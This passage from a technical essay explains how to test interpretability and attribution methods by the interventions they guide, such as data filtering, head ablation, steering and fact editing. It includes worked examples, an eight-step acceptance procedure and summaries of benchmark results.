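*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies a similar test to language models that explain their own answers. It compares a model's answers with and without a piece of information in the prompt to determine whether that information mattered, then uses the results to train models to report accurately what they relied on.

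## Testing an attribution against the intervention it will guide

An engineer who wants to know how removing a suspected cue affects a model can remove it and run the model again. Anyone deciding whether to rely on an attribution method can test it the same way for other interventions, by using the method to choose what to change, making the change, and measuring the result. The method that does best on this test may not be the one with the best rank correlation, even when effects are additive.

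Suppose a training set has five blocks, and removing each one lowers a model's rate of harmful answers by 12, 5, 4, 3 and 2 percentage points respectively. Method A swaps the first two blocks and ranks the rest correctly, so its rank correlation with the true effects is 0.9. Method B ranks the first block correctly but reverses the order of the other four, so its correlation is 0.

| Blocks removed | Best possible | Method A | Method B | Random (average) |
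|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 12 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 | 17 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 21 | 20.8 |

If an engineer can remove only one block, method B is the better choice, because method A would do slightly worse than picking a block at random. For two, three or four blocks, method A is better and picks the best possible set each time. The two correlations are not enough to choose between the methods without knowing how many blocks will be removed.

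### An acceptance procedure

The test has eight steps:

1. Write down the intervention, including the operation, the budget and the measure of behaviour. For example, delete 2% of the fine-tuning documents, retrain from the same starting model, and count harmful answers to 500 questions.
2. Set the smallest effect worth having and the largest acceptable damage to other behaviours before seeing any results.
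3. Check that the unchanged model shows the behaviour reliably.
4. Let the attribution method choose its items using one set of prompts, and keep a separate set for measuring the result.
5. Apply the intervention at several strengths, such as half the budget, the full budget and twice the budget.
6. At each strength, apply the same operation to several random sets of the same size.
7. Do the same with the best cheap alternative, such as a language-model judge for filtering, one fixed layer for editing, or a plain instruction in the prompt for steering.
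8. Repeat the comparison with new seeds if the intervention involves training.

Let $E(k)$ be the effect at budget $k$, counted as positive when it goes in the desired direction, and $D(k)$ the damage. The engineer accepts the method if its effect is large enough to be useful and

$$E_{\text{method}}(k) - \max\{E_{\text{random}}(k),\, E_{\text{alternative}}(k),\, 0\} > \text{margin}, \qquad D_{\text{method}}(k) \le D_{\max}.$$

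The zero stands for leaving the model unchanged, and the margin allows for noise. The comparison excludes any alternative that does too much damage. If the method and the alternative do equally well, the engineer can use whichever takes fewer resources.

In the five-block example, a single random draw has a one-in-five chance of picking the best block and looking as good as method B, so step 6 needs several draws. If the measured rate also varies between training runs with different seeds, with a standard deviation of 2 points, three runs per method give a standard error of about 1.6 points for the difference between two methods. That is enough to detect the 7-point gap at one block but not the 3-point gap at two blocks, for which eight runs per method would be safer.

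### A good ranking that did worse than no intervention

An attribution method can rank interventions well even when none of them is worth making. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) describes such a case in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name. The intervention ablated a set of attention heads to reduce the model's margin in favour of the right name by a target amount, either 0.5 or 1. An estimator was trained on 160 measured sets to predict the average effects of new ones. It then selected one set from each of 48 candidate pools to get an average effect close to the target.

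The estimator's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.938 with the measured average effects. But on new prompts, the chosen sets missed the target by 1.076 on average. Leaving the model unchanged would have missed it by 0.75, the average of 0.5 and 1.

The problem was variation between prompts. If $Y$ is the effect on one prompt and $t$ is the target, the average miss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}|Y - t| = \big|\mathbb{E}[Y] - t\big| + J.$$

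$J$ is the extra miss that comes from this variation. If the target is 1, a set that lowers the margin by 1 on every prompt always hits it, while a set that lowers the margin by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the rest has the same average effect but misses by 1 every time. For the sets the estimator chose, the average effect contributed 0.433 to the miss and variation contributed 0.643. In a related test with three targets, even choosing by the true average effects gave a miss of 0.927, compared with 0.749 for the best available choices.

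The ranking was nearly correct but failed as a guide because the task required an effect of a certain size on each prompt. Training an estimator on the same measurements to predict the miss itself reduced the miss to 0.833, which was still worse than no intervention. The unedited model also did badly on some sentence templates, so Erramilli repeated the test on templates the model handled well, with a target of 1 and the option of ablating nothing. Predicting the miss then gave a miss of 0.891, compared with 1.000 for leaving the model alone and 1.093 for choosing by average effect.

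Choosing interventions by average effect doesn't always fail. On a copying task in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the miss from 1.727 with no intervention to 0.955, while choosing by directly predicting the miss reduced it to 0.870.

### Matching the measure to the use

Different uses need different measures of success.

| Planned use | Measure that decides it | Damage to look for |
|---|---|---|
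| Filtering training data | Joint effect of the removed set after retraining | Lost knowledge or skills |
| Rewriting or relabelling data | Effect of the new version at the budget | Overcautious answers |
| Editing a fact | Effect at the chosen layer, and persistence after further training | Wrong answers about similar subjects |
| Ablating components | Joint effect of the whole set | Loss of unrelated abilities |
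| Steering | Slope of actual on predicted effect at several strengths | Incoherent text |
| Advising a rejected applicant | Sign accuracy for feasible changes | Changes that lower the person's chances |
| Auditing for a spurious cue | Effect of removing the cue | Accidental changes to the rest of the input |

Sign accuracy is the share of items whose effect has the predicted direction. It suits applicants, since each person acts on only one or two features. It is less useful for a group of changes, because it counts small and large effects equally. Suppose a method predicts that ten changes will each help, but nine help by 1 point each and one hurts by 12. The sign accuracy is 90%, but making all ten changes leaves the engineer 3 points worse off.

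The slope of actual effects regressed on predicted effects shows whether an engineer can use the predictions to set the strength of an intervention. Suppose someone steers a model in small steps until an internal readout reaches the desired value. The readout and the true quantity both start 1 unit short, but the true quantity moves 0.8 units for each unit the readout moves. When the readout reaches the desired value, the true quantity is still 0.2 units short. Erramilli trained 12 small Transformers and predicted such errors from the starting mismatch and the difference in response. The predictions had the right sign in 96% of conditions and a correlation of 0.952 with the actual errors. The slope can change at higher strengths, so the engineer should fit it over the range they plan to use.

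For filtering and ablation, the engineer should measure the effect of the chosen set as a whole, since individual effects may not add up. If their sum is accurate at several budgets, it may be safe to use for budgets in between.

To measure whether an edit persists, the engineer needs to give the edited and unedited models the same further training. Suppose an edit lowers the rate of harmful answers from 40% to 10%, and ordinary fine-tuning then raises it to 30%. Measured against the original 40%, 10 points of the 30-point reduction remain. But if the same fine-tuning lowers the unedited model's rate to 36%, only 6 points are due to the edit. An engineer worried about deliberate reversal should also retrain the edited model on examples of the removed behaviour, as in the earlier test that brought back forgotten facts about athletes.

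### Benchmarks for components and features

Several benchmarks already score attribution methods by intervening. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, test whether a method can find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to perform a task. They keep the highest-scoring connections, replace the rest with activations from a contrasting input, and measure the model's preference $m$ for the right answer over the contrasting one. The circuit's faithfulness is

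$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}.$$

If the preference is 4 in the full model, −4 with nothing kept and 2 with the circuit, the circuit recovers 6 of the 8 points, so its faithfulness is 0.75. Faithfulness is measured at circuit sizes from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, which avoids judging a method at one convenient cut-off. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the resulting curve and rewards components that support the right answer. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalizes a circuit whose preference is either weaker or stronger than the full model's.

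The table gives some of the distances, where lower is better.

| How they scored connections | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A method that measures each connection's effect directly can still be a poor way to choose a set of connections. On Qwen, patching connections individually selected much worse circuits than the approximations did. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for patching because it is slow, so its ranking may have been noisy. They also note that this method ignores interactions between connections.

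A second part of the benchmark tests whether researchers have found where a model represents a concept. To add 17 and 25, a model might carry a one. Replacing the part of its activations that represents the carry with the corresponding part from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. At the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, this kind of swap gave the expected answer 65% of the time with directions trained for the purpose, 58% with individual neurons and 55% with sparse autoencoder features. Across all the tasks, Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons.

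Researchers have since improved the circuit scores by changing how they use existing attributions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One team averaged the attribution scores from several methods, which raised the performance ratio on IOI in GPT-2 Small to 2.43, from 1.85 for a leading single method. A ratio above 1 means the circuits favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model did, so this would be the wrong measure for someone who wants to reproduce the model's behaviour.

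Another team noticed that some connections had positive scores on some examples and negative scores on others. They resampled the data, dropped the connections whose sign was unstable, and changed how they selected from the rest. With these changes, the circuit-model distance on IOI was 0.01 to 0.04 in all four models. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching. An engineer can copy the sign check with little effort, but needs to test the resulting selection on their own model and task.

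These circuit tests measure whether components are sufficient for a behaviour, so someone who wants to remove the behaviour still has to test whether those components are necessary for it.

### Comparing steering with a prompt

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) evaluated methods by how well they steer a model. They tried to make four language models mention ten simple topics, such as coffee, yoga or San Francisco, while answering 210 open-ended prompts. At several intervention strengths, they measured how often the topic appeared and how coherent the text was. To compare methods with different scales, they expressed strength as the size of the change in the activation divided by the size of the original activation.

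Stronger steering made the models mention the topic more often until the success rate levelled off, and very strong steering made them repeat themselves. The best steering results generally came from the logit lens, which reads an activation as a prediction of the next word. Bhalla and colleagues ran it in reverse to push the activation towards the topic, and also tried a version with an extra trained layer. These two methods succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time, with coherence close to that of the unedited models. But asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any steering method.

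Linear probes did badly as steering directions, even though every probe recognised its topic in test sentences with 100% accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes had often learned differences between the training sentences other than topic. Sparse autoencoder features also needed large changes to work, partly because their labels were unreliable. One feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes represented beans instead.

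Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". They propose testing whether a method beats prompting or fine-tuning, works across models and seeds, and leaves unrelated abilities intact. Their criteria omit persistence after further training, which an engineer who plans to keep training the model would have to add. They accept that exploratory research can be valuable before anyone knows how to use it. That is a good reason to publish a method that fails the acceptance test, but not to act on its scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes five dimensions for evaluating work on model internals and argues that no single one is enough.

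Jiao and colleagues scored training-data attribution methods on selecting data, filtering out unsafe examples and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simpler methods sometimes matched or beat attribution. An engineer therefore can't assume that the method that traces facts best will also be good at filtering out unsafe examples.

### Screening and the cost of retraining

Testing a filter requires retraining, but for a single decision this can take less computation than calculating a rank correlation. Suppose an engineer tests three budgets with five seeds each. The original data needs 5 runs, and random removal, the low-compute alternative and the attribution method need 15 each, for a total of 50. In Li and colleagues' work on LoRIF, calculating the linear datamodeling score, a rank correlation, for GPT-2 Small took 500 runs on half the data each, roughly the computation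 of 250 full runs.

Each additional method adds 15 runs to the direct test but none to the linear datamodeling score, so the score needs fewer runs in total once there are around 15 methods. A rank correlation is therefore a reasonable way to narrow a long list of methods, if it tests the planned operation and the engineer then tests the best few methods directly. For a very small budget, the engineer should instead screen methods by the measured effect of their top few items, because a correlation over all the items would eliminate method B in the five-block example.

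A direct test is essential if the planned operation differs from the one used to measure the correlation, if the chosen items may overlap, if the engineer needs an effect of a certain size, or if the change could damage other behaviours. At least one of these conditions holds for most filtering, editing and steering.

Substitutes for retraining that need less compute can help with screening but have the same limits. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, added mislabelled examples to eight language datasets, removed the 30% of examples with the most harmful influence scores, and retrained with ten seeds. They tested whether the share of mislabelled examples that a filter caught predicted the retrained model's accuracy. When scores were averaged across layers in the ordinary way, the correlations were mostly 0.5 to 0.7. When each layer voted on which examples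 to remove, most correlations rose to between 0.7 and 0.9 for two models, but they were only 0.2 to 0.6 for Llama-3.2 1B.

Llama was also the model where a direct test mattered most, because with ordinary averaging none of the influence methods beat random removal, even when they had removed many of the mislabelled examples. An engineer who only counted the bad labels a filter caught could have accepted one that was no better than random removal.

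For models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, Li and colleagues considered the linear datamodeling score infeasible and used a test called tail-patch instead. The test trains the finished model for one more step on the highest-scoring training examples for an answer and measures how much the answer's probability rises. On GPT-2 Small, methods with a higher linear datamodeling score generally did better on this test too, except for one that simply compares activations. But tail-patch measures only the effect of a little extra training on some examples, so it cannot show whether the model would still learn the same answer from other documents if a filter removed those examples.

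Jiao and colleagues use less compute to test data selection by continuing from a partly trained model for 200 steps instead of training a new one. This more closely matches a plan that changes only the later data. It would miss anything the model had already learned, which seriously limits its use for testing filters.

Components are much faster to test. On the Qwen copying task, Erramilli ranked all 784 attention heads by where they attended, then ablated only the top 32, one at a time. Ablating the eight heads selected from these together lowered the model's margin by 3.45 on new prompts. Ablating eight control heads, matched by layer, output size and other properties, lowered it by 0.17. The attention ranking only saved time, and the evidence for using the selected heads came from the ablations.

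An engineer who can afford only one full-scale training run can run the whole acceptance procedure on a smaller model and use the large run to check the result. Without a random comparison at full scale, they will not know how much of the change came from the attribution method. They can still measure whether the behaviour changed enough and whether the damage is acceptable, and keep the original model in case either check fails.
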